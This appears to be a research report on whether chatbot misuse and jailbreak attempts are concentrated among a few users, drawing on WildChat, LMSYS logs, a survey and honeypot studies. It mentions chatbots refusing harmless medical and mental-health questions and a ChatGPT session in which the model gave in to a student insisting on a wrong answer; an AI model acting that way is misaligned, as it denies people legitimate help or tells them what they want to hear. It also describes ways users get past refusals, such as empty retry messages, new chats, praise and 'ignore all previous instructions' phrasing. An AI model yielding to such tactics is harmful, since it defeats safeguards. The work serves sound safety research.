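A high repeat share can arise because many addresses return or because a few returning addresses send most of the conversations. In the risky sample for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, nearly half the addresses came back at least once. In the risky GPT-4o-mini sample, about a tenth came back, and they sent 80% of the conversations. Only the second pattern suggests that a company could cut the traffic sharply by acting on a few accounts.

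### What the repeat shares can and can't show

Kireyev counts a conversation as risky if OpenAI's moderation tool scores its first message above 0.01 out of 1. This threshold is low enough to include 39% of the general GPT-4o sample, 48% of the GPT-4o-mini sample and 82% of the GPT-4.1-mini sample. A medical exam question about the facial nerve, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, scored 0.012. In the samples selected for risky content, the models refused between 4% and 16% of first messages. Someone who appears often in these samples may therefore never have tried to get around a refusal.

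Larger samples also include more repeats. Suppose a person has ten conversations. A sample that takes one conversation in ten has a 26% chance of including at least two of them, while a sample that takes half has a 99% chance. The ten samples differ in size and may cover different fractions of each model's traffic, so small differences between their repeat shares mean little.

The repeat share is also a different measure from the share of conversations held by the top 1% of addresses. If 500 addresses each hold two conversations, the repeat share is 100%, but the top 1% of addresses hold 1% of the conversations. The repeat share falls to 40% if one address holds 400 conversations and 600 others hold one each, while the top 1%'s share rises to about 40%.

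For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it is possible to estimate the share of the busiest 10% of addresses, because that group contains all or nearly all of the repeaters:

| Model | Share of the busiest 10%, general traffic | Share of the busiest 10%, risky sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40–44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 66–80% |

Risky traffic was therefore more concentrated than general traffic for GPT-4o-mini, but slightly less concentrated for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's repeat share was also lower in the risky sample (34%) than in general traffic (44%), so risky requests from regular users can't alone explain repeat use.

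### Heavy use or a higher rate?

A few people could account for many of the risky conversations just because they chat more than others. Kireyev's count of the addresses behind the risky conversations in the general samples can be used to test this.

In the GPT-4o-mini sample, 48% of the conversations were risky, but they came from only 26% of the addresses (1,796 of 6,813). If every conversation had the same 48% chance of being risky, at least 48% of addresses should have had a risky one, since even an address with a single conversation would have that chance. Heavy use alone therefore can't explain the pattern, and some addresses must have had risky conversations at a far higher rate than others.

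For GPT-4o, risky conversations made up 39% of the sample and came from 37% of the addresses (3,441 of 9,260). Because these shares are almost equal, there is much less room for a distinct group of addresses with a high rate of risky conversations.

Kireyev's margins of error also hint at how unevenly people used the chatbot. Conversations from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people, and a careful analysis widens the margin of error to account for this. In the risky GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, grouping conversations by address made the standard error 6.55 times as large. If all 10,130 addresses had sent about three conversations each, grouping could have multiplied it by at most √3, or about 1.7. A factor of 6.55 requires at least one address with about 43 conversations (6.55² ≈ 43), and one such address would hardly be enough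 unless it had a very large influence on the result.

### Many people at one address

In all of these figures, each address counts as one person. That can be badly wrong, because everyone in an office, dormitory or household may share one address, as can a great many customers of a mobile carrier or VPN (a service that relays a customer's traffic).

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) wanted to follow individual users through the public version of the later release, so they first tried to remove shared networks. They dropped any address associated with more than three countries, states or languages, and any address with more than 161 conversations. They chose 161 because it was the highest conversation count that at least ten addresses shared.

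These rules removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, which works out to about 0.2% of the addresses and 21% of the conversations, or roughly 218 conversations per removed address. The busiest 3,099 addresses must have at least as many conversations as the ones Hicke and Tomlinson removed, so the top 0.2% of addresses account for at least 21% of the conversations, though the top 0.2% of people may account for much less.

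The 21% could reflect extremely heavy use by individuals or addresses shared by many people. An average of 218 conversations over the release's 29 months is fewer than two a week, which one person could easily manage. Fifty students sharing an address, with four or five conversations each, would look the same in the log. Hicke and Tomlinson do not break the removals down by rule, and none of the rules identifies a crowd with certainty. One translator working in four languages, for example, would fail the language rule.

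The limit of 161 conversations is a particular problem for a study of misuse because it removes the people the study is meant to find. The repeat addresses in Kireyev's risky GPT-4.1-mini sample averaged roughly 100 conversations in that sample alone, so a similar limit could well remove many of them.

Reading the conversations from an address sometimes helps show who used it. In *WILDVIS*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a search tool that lists all the conversations from a hashed address, which they treat as one user. They searched for "Visa Officer" in conversations that contained personal details and found several from one address. The rest of its history suggested a user at an immigration firm who was disclosing clients' sensitive information. The text revealed the misuse, but either one employee or several sharing the office connection could have written it. A company with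 separate logins could tell these cases apart, unless the staff also shared an account.

### One person at many addresses

The opposite error is to count one person several times. A phone gets a new address when it moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network, and a VPN user can change address at will. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that they probably missed conversations when people changed devices or networks.

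The two errors distort concentration in opposite directions. If one person makes five jailbreak attempts from each of 20 addresses, that person looks like 20 people, and concentration looks lower than it is. If 100 people make one attempt each through a university network that shares one address, they look like one very persistent user. Nobody knows which error is larger in WildChat.

Gupta and colleagues merged addresses with similar prompts to reduce the first error. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) instead used a text filter to exclude one prolific user from the public release. It removed every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, the characters of *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. This filter works wherever the person connects from, but it also removes other fans' conversations about the characters and any conversation that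 mentions a friend named Monika.

Similar messages from the same address can also support the assumption that an address stands for one person. In three of the risky samples, Kireyev paired refused conversations with very similar ones that the model had answered. In 77% to 84% of the pairs, both conversations came from the same address, and in 85% to 96%, both fell within the same month. Unrelated people on a shared network are unlikely to send nearly the same message so often, so most of these pairs probably came from a person or program repeating a request.

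Deshmukh and colleagues found that when people revised an earlier story prompt, they did so in a new conversation 94.2% of the time. A researcher who looked only within conversations would have missed nearly all of these revisions, so linking conversations with a faulty identifier is still much better than not linking them.

### Automated traffic from September 2024

From September 2024, the number of conversations and addresses in WildChat rises in large spikes, which Hicke and Tomlinson attribute to software repeatedly sending the same kind of prompt. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. By this definition, conversations from 774 templates make up 39% of the public release.

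The most common template, which appears in 200,698 conversations, tells the model to play an AI called Zexy in a group chat on the gaming platform Blockman Go. One person may have set up this bot, but the messages it passed on came from many players, so counting addresses or operators would not show how many people were writing.

Other common templates are for extracting terms from financial text, translating recipes or screening job advertisements. Three of the ten most common contain the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which is also common in jailbreak prompts. Two of the three are for processing job advertisements, and the other is for generating film descriptions in Russian. A keyword search for jailbreaks would wrongly count all 72,825 conversations that use these three templates as attempts, and might rank the people who ran the software among the site's most persistent jailbreakers.

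The change in traffic also shows up in other researchers' filtering. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) dropped English conversations whose opening message contained a seven-word phrase that appeared more than 100 times in the data. This removed 36% of the conversations from the earlier release and 76% of those added in the later one.

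Automated traffic doesn't always come from repeat addresses. During the spikes, the share of conversations from previously active addresses fell sharply, which suggests that much of the automated traffic came from addresses new to the log. The public release averages 1.7 conversations per address, compared with about five in the first full release. Adding back the conversations labeled toxic would raise the average to 2.6 at most.

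This might explain the low repeat shares for GPT-4o, since both of its samples date from August to November 2024. A program that keeps changing its address would look like many one-time visitors. Kireyev did not test this explanation, and the GPT-4o-mini samples cover the same months and others, but their repeat shares are not as low.

Removing the templated conversations more than halves the spikes, but the number of users remains unusually high, so Hicke and Tomlinson left data from after August 2024 out of their main analysis. A study of persistent users would need a similar cutoff or a way to tell people from software. The second option is better for finding people who use scripts to send jailbreaks.

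### How stable are people's habits?

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which recognizes returning users by account logins and cookies. They followed 11,905 people who appeared to be new to Copilot between April and September 2024. To include enough heavy users, they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more active days.

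Among Copilot users in general, the number of active days follows a power law with an exponential cutoff. Under a plain power law, doubling the number of days always divides the number of users by the same factor, so there are many one-day visitors and a long tail of regulars. With the cutoff, the tail thins out faster at the far end. Some cutoff is inevitable because nobody could be active on more than 183 days in the period. Hicke and Tomlinson don't give the curve's parameters, so readers can't use it to calculate a figure for the top 1%. The curve also counts days rather than prompts, so someone who sent 500 prompts in an afternoon would count as active for one day.

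The heaviest Copilot users wrote more complex messages, completed more tasks and did more professional work. To see whether people learned these habits or already had them when they began, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. Message complexity rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes and were present from the start.

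Copilot users as a group changed during those six months, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Individual users tended to pursue about 10–30% fewer different purposes and subjects over time.

If misuse is as stable as other habits, a few days of an account's history could be a good guide to what its owner will do next. But Hicke and Tomlinson did not study misuse, and a refusal might change a person's behavior in ways that ordinary use does not. People who changed in opposite directions could also cancel out in their averages.

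The Copilot data is another reason not to confuse heavy users with persistent ones. Pornographic subjects made up 0.6% of conversations among people active on 1–10 days, but only about 0.2% among those active on 26 days or more. In WildChat, the share was higher in the most active group (0.7%) than in the least active (0.4%). The shares are small, and the WildChat figures exclude conversations labeled toxic, but they show that the link between heavy use and sexual content can differ between services.

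WildChat's light users also differ from Copilot's in what they use the chatbot for. Even among WildChat addresses active on 1–10 days, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for light Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the overall difference in subject matter with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.28 between WildChat and light Copilot users, and 0.19 between WildChat and heavy ones. WildChat's closer match to heavy users is the main basis for their view that it over-represents such users.

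That view is hard to reconcile with the low number of conversations per address, unless many apparent one-time visitors were experienced users who did most of their chatting elsewhere, or regulars whose addresses kept changing. Both explanations are plausible. If regulars' addresses often changed, address counts understate how much of WildChat's traffic comes from returning people.

### The missing figure

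Nobody appears to have published the share of flagged conversations or jailbreak attempts that comes from the top 1% of addresses or accounts, or a Gini coefficient for either, whether for WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or the major chatbots. The companies that run those chatbots could calculate these figures most reliably.

The nearest published figures don't measure jailbreaking specifically. Gupta and colleagues report the share that came from the most active users, but for fiction. Deshmukh and colleagues found 275,635 story prompts from 14,404 addresses, very unevenly distributed, with an average of 19 per address and a median of two. Kireyev's samples come closest. They can be used to estimate that a tenth of addresses sent 66–80% of the risky GPT-4o-mini conversations, but "risky" is much broader than jailbreaking.

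The public version of the later release can't fill the gap, because it leaves out conversations labeled toxic. Someone with 500 conversations, 450 of them toxic, would appear in it as a moderate user with 50 non-toxic ones, and someone with only toxic conversations would not appear at all. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* and *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response times affect chatbot use, both rely on this version, which is reasonable for their questions but would not be for a study of misuse. The public version also still contains explicit material, since Deshmukh and colleagues found many erotic prompts among the conversations labeled non-toxic.

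A researcher with access to the restricted version could count flagged conversations per address in an afternoon. Measuring jailbreak attempts would take longer, because they would first have to be identified. The researcher would need to report either result with and without suspected shared networks, merged addresses and templated traffic, because each choice could change the top 1%'s share considerably.

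## What users do after a refusal

Repeat addresses show that some people kept returning to WildChat, but not what they did after a model refused them. Kireyev used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how often a refusal makes people stop, then sorted the messages of those who continued.

Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones would be misleading, because refusals are most common for risky prompts, and people who send those are less likely to continue whatever the reply. Users of Koala-13B, an open chatbot from 2023, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev accounted for the content of the prompts, the difference shrank to 3 points.

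### Chance as an experiment

The method relies on randomness in a chatbot's replies. When people send the same prompt and the chatbot refuses only some of them, the difference in how often the two groups continue is an estimate of the refusal's effect.

For conversations whose opening message scored above the low risk threshold, Kireyev looked only at the model's first reply and whether the user sent anything after it. Software turned each opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

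One method pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that has nearly the same embedding and risk score. The embedding is essential, because when Kireyev matched on the risk score alone, a request for Python code to "destroy world" was paired with a medical exam question.

Matching throws away every refused conversation without a close twin, so the main method uses all the conversations and two statistical predictions for each. The first is the chance that the prompt would draw a refusal. The second is the chance that the user would continue after an answer. Call the gap between what the user did (1 for continuing, 0 for leaving) and the second prediction the surprise. Then:

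effect of refusal = (sum of surprises after refusals − weighted sum of surprises after answers) ÷ number of refusals

The answered conversations are used to correct errors in the predictions. Each is weighted by its chance of being refused divided by its chance of being answered, so those most like the refused conversations count most.

Kireyev works through the calculation for one prompt, a request for an episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotizes another to act like a dog. The prompt appears word for word in ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. In one of the refused conversations, the predicted chance that the user would continue after an answer was 29%, but the user left. The surprise is therefore −0.29, which lowers the estimate.

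The user who got the answer also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of staying. (The two predictions differ because they come from models trained on different parts of the data.) This second error suggests that the predictions were too high for such prompts, so correcting for it moves the estimate back up. The error is −0.37, and its weight is close to 1 because a refusal and an answer were estimated to be about equally likely, so subtracting it adds about 0.37. Over all 36,410 conversations in the sample, the result is −13.4 points.

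The method assumes that nothing missing from the embedding and the risk score affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. That is fairly plausible for a first reply, which depends on little besides the prompt. But an embedding can miss a detail, such as a phrase from a known jailbreak, that makes a refusal more likely and also marks a more determined user. In six of the 13 samples with precise estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. In the other seven, a weaker one could be enough.

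Very strict models are hard to study this way. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, many of them so predictably that there were few similar answered prompts to compare them with.

### How many people stop

In seven of the 13 samples, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

Kireyev reports each effect and its threshold, the share of supposed refusals that would have to be labeling mistakes to erase the effect. The underlying rates in the last two columns below are calculated from those two numbers. For the original GPT-4, for example, the effect is −17.4 points and the threshold is 51.3%, so about 34% of users would have continued after an answer (17.4 ÷ 0.513) and 17% did so after a refusal.

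| Sample | Effect, in points (95% interval) | Continued after a refusal | Expected after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | | | |
| Vicuna-33B | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 18% | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 22% | 30% |
| Koala-13B | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | 8% | 11% |
| Llama-13B, no chat or safety training | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | 7% | 7% |
| **WildChat, general traffic** | | | |
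| GPT-4o | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 2% | 3% |
| **WildChat, selected for risky content** | | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 17% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 21% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 7% | 10% |
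| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | 33% | 25% |

Multiplying the calculated rates by the number of refusals in each sample gives almost exactly the 3,046 continued conversations that Kireyev counted, so the rates are unlikely to be far off.

With the first two GPT-4 versions, a refusal cut the number of people who continued by about half. With GPT-4.1-mini, almost nobody continued after either a refusal or an answer, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that users were indifferent to refusals. The sample also dates from the period of heavy automated traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* describes. A program that sends one prompt per conversation would produce the same result whether or not the model refused.

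GPT-4o appears twice because the general sample also contains risky conversations. The effect in the general sample was more than twice as large as in the sample selected for risk. Kireyev takes this as a sign that the effect of a refusal depends on a model's users as well as on the model. This is plausible, but the two intervals overlap.

Across the 13 samples, users sent another message after 3,046 of 22,242 refusals, or about 14%. Most of the other 86% would have left anyway. Based on the effects above, only about 19% would have continued if the model had answered.

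The effects also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Kireyev used only the labels from WildGuard, an open classifier, six of the seven negative effects remained clear, but the effect for Vicuna-13B shrank to −1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This check did not group conversations by user, which makes its intervals too narrow.

### What the others send next

Of the 3,046 follow-up messages, 395 were empty. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, sorted the rest, and 1,987 follow-ups to answers, into categories. The last column shows calculated rates per 1,000 refusals.

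| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or rewords the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 69 |
| Escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% | 23 |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% | 12 |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10 |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% | 3 |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Empty message | – | – | 18 |
| No message | – | – | 863 |

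The 58% who retried after a refusal are weak evidence of persistence, because the same category accounts for 83% of messages after an answer. There it includes anyone who refines a request, such as by asking for a shorter poem. The share also depends heavily on the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat messages with a different scheme, and its figures imply that 43% of follow-ups were new attempts at an earlier request.

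Escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, which makes it more informative. But Kireyev did not match the prompts for this comparison. Users who were refused had often asked for riskier things, and some might have used a jailbreak in their next message even if the model had answered.

Users can also pressure a model by praising it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that many of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts that led to praise for the model were jailbreak attempts, with users encouraging it to keep producing harmful content. A classifier could easily misclassify such praise as ordinary thanks.

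The 20% amounts to about 517 messages, and Kireyev doesn't say how many addresses sent them. The table therefore shows that escalation happens, but not whether a few persistent users are responsible.

### The sample in which refusals seemed to keep people talking

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users appeared 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal. If every conversation came from a different person, the interval would be +6.0 to +10.3, a clear effect. When Kireyev grouped the conversations by address, the interval widened to between −5.9 and +22.2, so the true effect could be negative, zero or strongly positive.

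Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to persistent users, who treat a refusal as an obstacle. The best evidence is the empty messages, which made up 41% of follow-ups to refusals in this sample, compared with at most 5.5% in any other. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Accidental clicks are an unlikely explanation, because only 1.3% of follow-ups to answers in the same sample were empty.

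An estimated 350 of the sample's 2,613 refusals were followed by an empty message. If these empty messages did not count as continuing, about 19% of users would have continued after a refusal, compared with an expected 24% after an answer. The effect would be about −5 percentage points, similar to the effects for other models.

Short refusals may have encouraged these quick retries. Half of the refusals in this sample were 62 characters or shorter. The estimated effect was +14.3 points for the shorter half and −0.3 for the longer half, but both intervals include zero.

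The matched pairs also suggest persistence. In 455 of the 739 pairs, the two prompts were nearly identical, and most pairs came from a single address. Someone who wants a particular text may leave once the model writes it and keep trying only after a refusal. Comparing that person's refused and answered conversations would make refusal appear to prolong conversations. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the matching estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9, with an interval of −3.5 to +7.3.

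That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same change lowered the estimates even more for the two GPT-4 Turbo samples, which had no positive effect to explain. Those estimates fell from −11.9 to −27.6 and from −3.8 to −10.1. Kireyev notes that prompts from different users were less alike, so poorer matches may account for some of the drop in all three samples.

After a refusal, people in the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample differed from the other users only in their empty messages. Retries and escalations together made up 78% of their non-empty messages, the same share as across all 13 samples. Jailbreak tactics made up 17.3%, slightly below the overall figure but well above the 4.6% after answers in the same sample.

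Grouping conversations by address shows that some addresses sent dozens of them, which fits the idea of a few persistent users. But the roughly 350 empty messages could have come from five people or from 200. Counting these messages by address would give better evidence than any of the comparisons above.

### Leaving one conversation to start another

Kireyev measures whether people continue within a conversation, so someone who gets a refusal, opens a new chat and pastes in the same request counts as having left.

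The ten copies of the *Encanto* prompt may be an example. The request is so specific that it probably came from one person, who would have started ten conversations to get one answer. Any of the first nine that ended with the refusal was recorded as a user giving up. Similarly, the person who sent the same DAN prompt in two WildChat conversations left the one in which the model refused and continued the other.

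Users may often retry a refused request in a new conversation. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, Kireyev matched 739 of the 2,613 refused conversations to one in which the model answered almost the same request. Roughly four out of five of these matches came from the same address, which works out to a little over a fifth of all the refusals. Some of the answers may have come before the refusals, so these may not all be retries. Still, a fifth is substantial next to the 33% who continued in the same conversation.

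In more than 30 ChatGPT sessions, *The Violation State* (2026) found that a request that violated copyright rules made the model more restrictive for the rest of the conversation, but this did not carry over to new conversations. Users who notice the pattern will open a new chat instead of arguing.

The 86% who sent no further message therefore include an unknown number of people who tried again elsewhere, and a negative effect may partly mean that refusals move retries into new conversations. People can also take the request to another company's chatbot, which no single log can record. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of everyday chatbot use, describes three options after an inadequate reply: abandoning the task, switching tools or trying to repair the conversation.

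The design also leaves out refusals that come later in a conversation. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes jailbreaks that develop over many messages and depend on what the model has already written. If a user opens harmlessly and is first refused at the fifth message, these data count that user as having received an answer.

### Innocent reasons to try again

People also persist because the model misunderstood them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. A chatbot told a woman who asked about ritual uses of a prayer that it couldn't break curses for her.

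Both wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. The woman eventually moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which she found less deep but more willing to guide her. The interviews explain why someone with a harmless request might reword it, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often people do. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal, and people with strong feelings about refusals may have been more likely to volunteer.

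*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of harmless rewording in logs collected from 36 students. One student pasted in a job interview question, "why are you qualified", and ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a coloring book, learned that ChatGPT couldn't see the images, called it a "dumbass" and left. Neither student wanted anything forbidden, but a count of follow-ups to refusals would include both the retry and the complaint.

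Programmers get such refusals too. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found phrases such as "I cannot" in 138 of 450 conversations. The sample favored conversations in which the model didn't simply supply a program, so the usual rate is probably lower. Most of these phrases concern the model's abilities, but in one case the model refused on ethical grounds to help collect data from websites.

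Users can escalate after a refusal for innocent reasons. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) cites people looking for emotional support who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy" after its safety rules were triggered. An automatic classifier could mistake pleading or anger from someone in distress for manipulation or a threat.

People may also try again because they prefer a bad answer to none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people saw correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with the refusals than with the false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, not forbidden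 content. If the same holds for safety refusals, explanations will raise satisfaction least among persistent users, who see the most refusals.

Users in chat logs mainly reword requests because an answer was poor, not because the model refused. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of the replies they sampled, and refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages. An account-level defense that counted reworded requests would therefore flag many ordinary users. To avoid this, it would also have to check whether the model had refused and what the user had asked for.

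Users who keep rewording a harmful request after a refusal are hard to distinguish automatically from users who clarify a harmless one. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector whose training data include 4,657 conversations in which a user rewords a harmful request after refusals until the model complies. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) treats a similar sequence as desirable when the request is harmless and the model helps after the user explains what they meant. A detector that learned to recognize only the sequence would also flag people who were clarifying harmless requests. The training data in the first paper also include safe conversations chosen to resemble attacks, which should reduce this problem.

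### Newer models and longer histories

The models in Kireyev's samples date from 2023 to 2025, and refusals have changed since GPT-3.5 Turbo's short replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of how language models refuse, 55% of refusals offered an alternative or changed the subject, and 39% actually provided an alternative. People may react differently to these refusals. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the estimated effect was −16.6 points for short refusals and −9.6 for long ones, which suggests that longer refusals drive fewer people away. However, the intervals overlap, and a determined user may also learn from a longer refusal what to change.

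Users may be especially likely to keep pushing when a chatbot's refusals never vary. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes refusals repeated word for word as a dead end in which the user either escalates or stops. This concerns a single conversation, but a company deciding whether to restrict an account would need to know whether people escalate over weeks or months.

WildChat has few long-term users to study. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted more than 2.6 million users in the later release, treating each address as a user. Nearly 95% had only one conversation, and just 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked escalation among users this active. Research on long conversations often measures the chatbot's behavior rather than the user's. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*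 (2026), for example, found that chatbots behaved in more concerning ways as conversations went on, but it used simulated users.

The closest evidence comes from the student logs, which cover more than a year. Students tended to use ChatGPT less after weeks in which it more often declined requests because of its limitations, but they were also less likely to stop using it altogether. Ammari and colleagues suggest that the students who reworded their requests stayed, while the others gradually left. If safety refusals have the same effect, a service would gradually have fewer refused users, but those who remained would be more persistent.

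One student's session with ChatGPT shows how a user might learn to apply pressure. Early on, the student kept insisting on a wrong answer, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times before settling on the student's choice. About a hundred turns later, the student tried this again on another question, writing "ur wrong" and sending the same line three times, but ChatGPT didn't give in. The student was disputing facts rather than a refusal, but someone whose jailbreak attempts sometimes work has a similar reason to keep pushing.

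## Comparisons: a user survey, exposed model servers, Reddit and Twitter

Most of the evidence on repeat users comes from WildChat, whose visitors were unusual. A survey, a set of decoy servers and two studies of social networks can help show whether harmful use usually comes from a few people. None measures jailbreak attempts per user on an ordinary chatbot.

### How many people say they have tried

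For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They screened 3,270 people, who closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing people who rushed or failed a quality check, they analyzed answers from 906 weekly users.

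Of these, 114 said they had tried once to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, and 117 said they had tried more than once. Together they make up 25% of the 906, or 28% of the 834 who said whether a chatbot had ever refused them. If the 906 are typical of weekly users, about 9% of UK adults were weekly users who had tried this by mid-2024.

Their reasons were fairly evenly divided: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 did it for fun, and 120 wanted particular information. Participants could choose more than one reason, and 103 did. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

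As those two cases suggest, the question covers more than jailbreak attempts, since anyone who reworded an innocent request after a mistaken refusal should have answered yes. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". The survey also misses some real attempts, because only people who remembered a refusal got the question. Someone who opened with a jailbreak and always got an answer would not have seen it.

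About two-thirds of the people who remembered a refusal had tried to get around one. That is compatible with Kireyev's finding that users sent another message after only 14% of refusals, because a person who gave up after nine refusals and pushed back after a tenth counts among the two-thirds but continued only 10% of the time.

### Many people can try while a few make most of the attempts

The survey counts people, not attempts. Participants could answer that they had tried "once" or "frequently", so someone who had tried three times and someone who tried every day probably chose the same option. Two invented scenarios fit the survey equally well:

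| | Attempts if nobody is very persistent | Attempts if ten people are |
|---|---|---|
| 114 people who tried once | 114 | 114 |
| 107 people who tried three times | 321 | 321 |
| 10 other repeat users | 30 (3 each) | 2,000 (200 each) |
| Total | 465 | 2,435 |
| Share from those ten people | 6% | 82% |

In both scenarios, a quarter of the 906 users have tried jailbreaking. In the second, just over 1% of users make 82% of the attempts, so a survey would show that jailbreaking is common, while a company's logs would show that most attempts come from a few accounts.

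Although the survey can't show which scenario is closer to the truth, it does show that when a few users account for much of the jailbreak traffic in a company's logs, the company shouldn't infer that hardly anyone else ever tries.

### Decoy servers and automated scanning

Many people run open AI models on their own machines with a program called Ollama, which does not require a login by default. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four decoys online that imitated Ollama servers but had no model behind them. Over 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

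Two decoys gave fixed replies, and the other two adapted their replies to a visitor's earlier requests. The traffic was extremely skewed. The median address sent two requests to a fixed-reply decoy and three to an adaptive one, but the busiest sent 63,690 to a single decoy. That address accounts for at least 22% of all the traffic, which helps explain why the average was 104 requests per address despite the low medians.

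Elzer and colleagues report that 65.72% of address–server pairs were returning visitors, but they counted any second request as a return. The typical gap between requests was only a few minutes, so many of these returns were probably part of a single visit. A few addresses, however, kept contacting the decoys for almost the whole 84 days.

Much of this was automated scanning, not people jailbreaking chatbots. About 79% of the requests were only for the server's software version or list of models. Most of the prompts were simple tests, such as multiplying 7 by 8 or repeating a phrase, which a program might send to check that a model works. Only 19 prompts were toxic, including a request for a methamphetamine recipe. The 63,690 requests therefore probably reflect how someone configured a scanner.

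The decoys also couldn't show what people do after a refusal, because there was no model to refuse them. Some visitors seemed to want a model that wouldn't refuse, since the decoys received 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to remove their tendency to refuse. A person who has one of these has little need for jailbreaks, and their requests to it would never appear in a chatbot company's logs.

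Traffic to other decoys was even more concentrated. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, which quotes GreyNoise's findings, reports that two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in 11 days while searching for badly configured servers. If the 91,403 sessions include these, the two addresses produced 88% of the total.

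### Toxic comments on Reddit

Social networks are a closer comparison in one respect, because people wrote most of the messages. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) studied comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and found that 3.1% of commenting accounts, or 929,000, posted all 14 million toxic comments.

The word "all" follows from how they counted. They used Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which scores each comment from 0 to 1 for severe toxicity. The count had two steps:

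1. An account was abusive if it had ever posted a comment that scored above 0.9.
2. Every comment above 0.8 from an abusive account then counted as toxic, but a comment with the same score from any other account did not.

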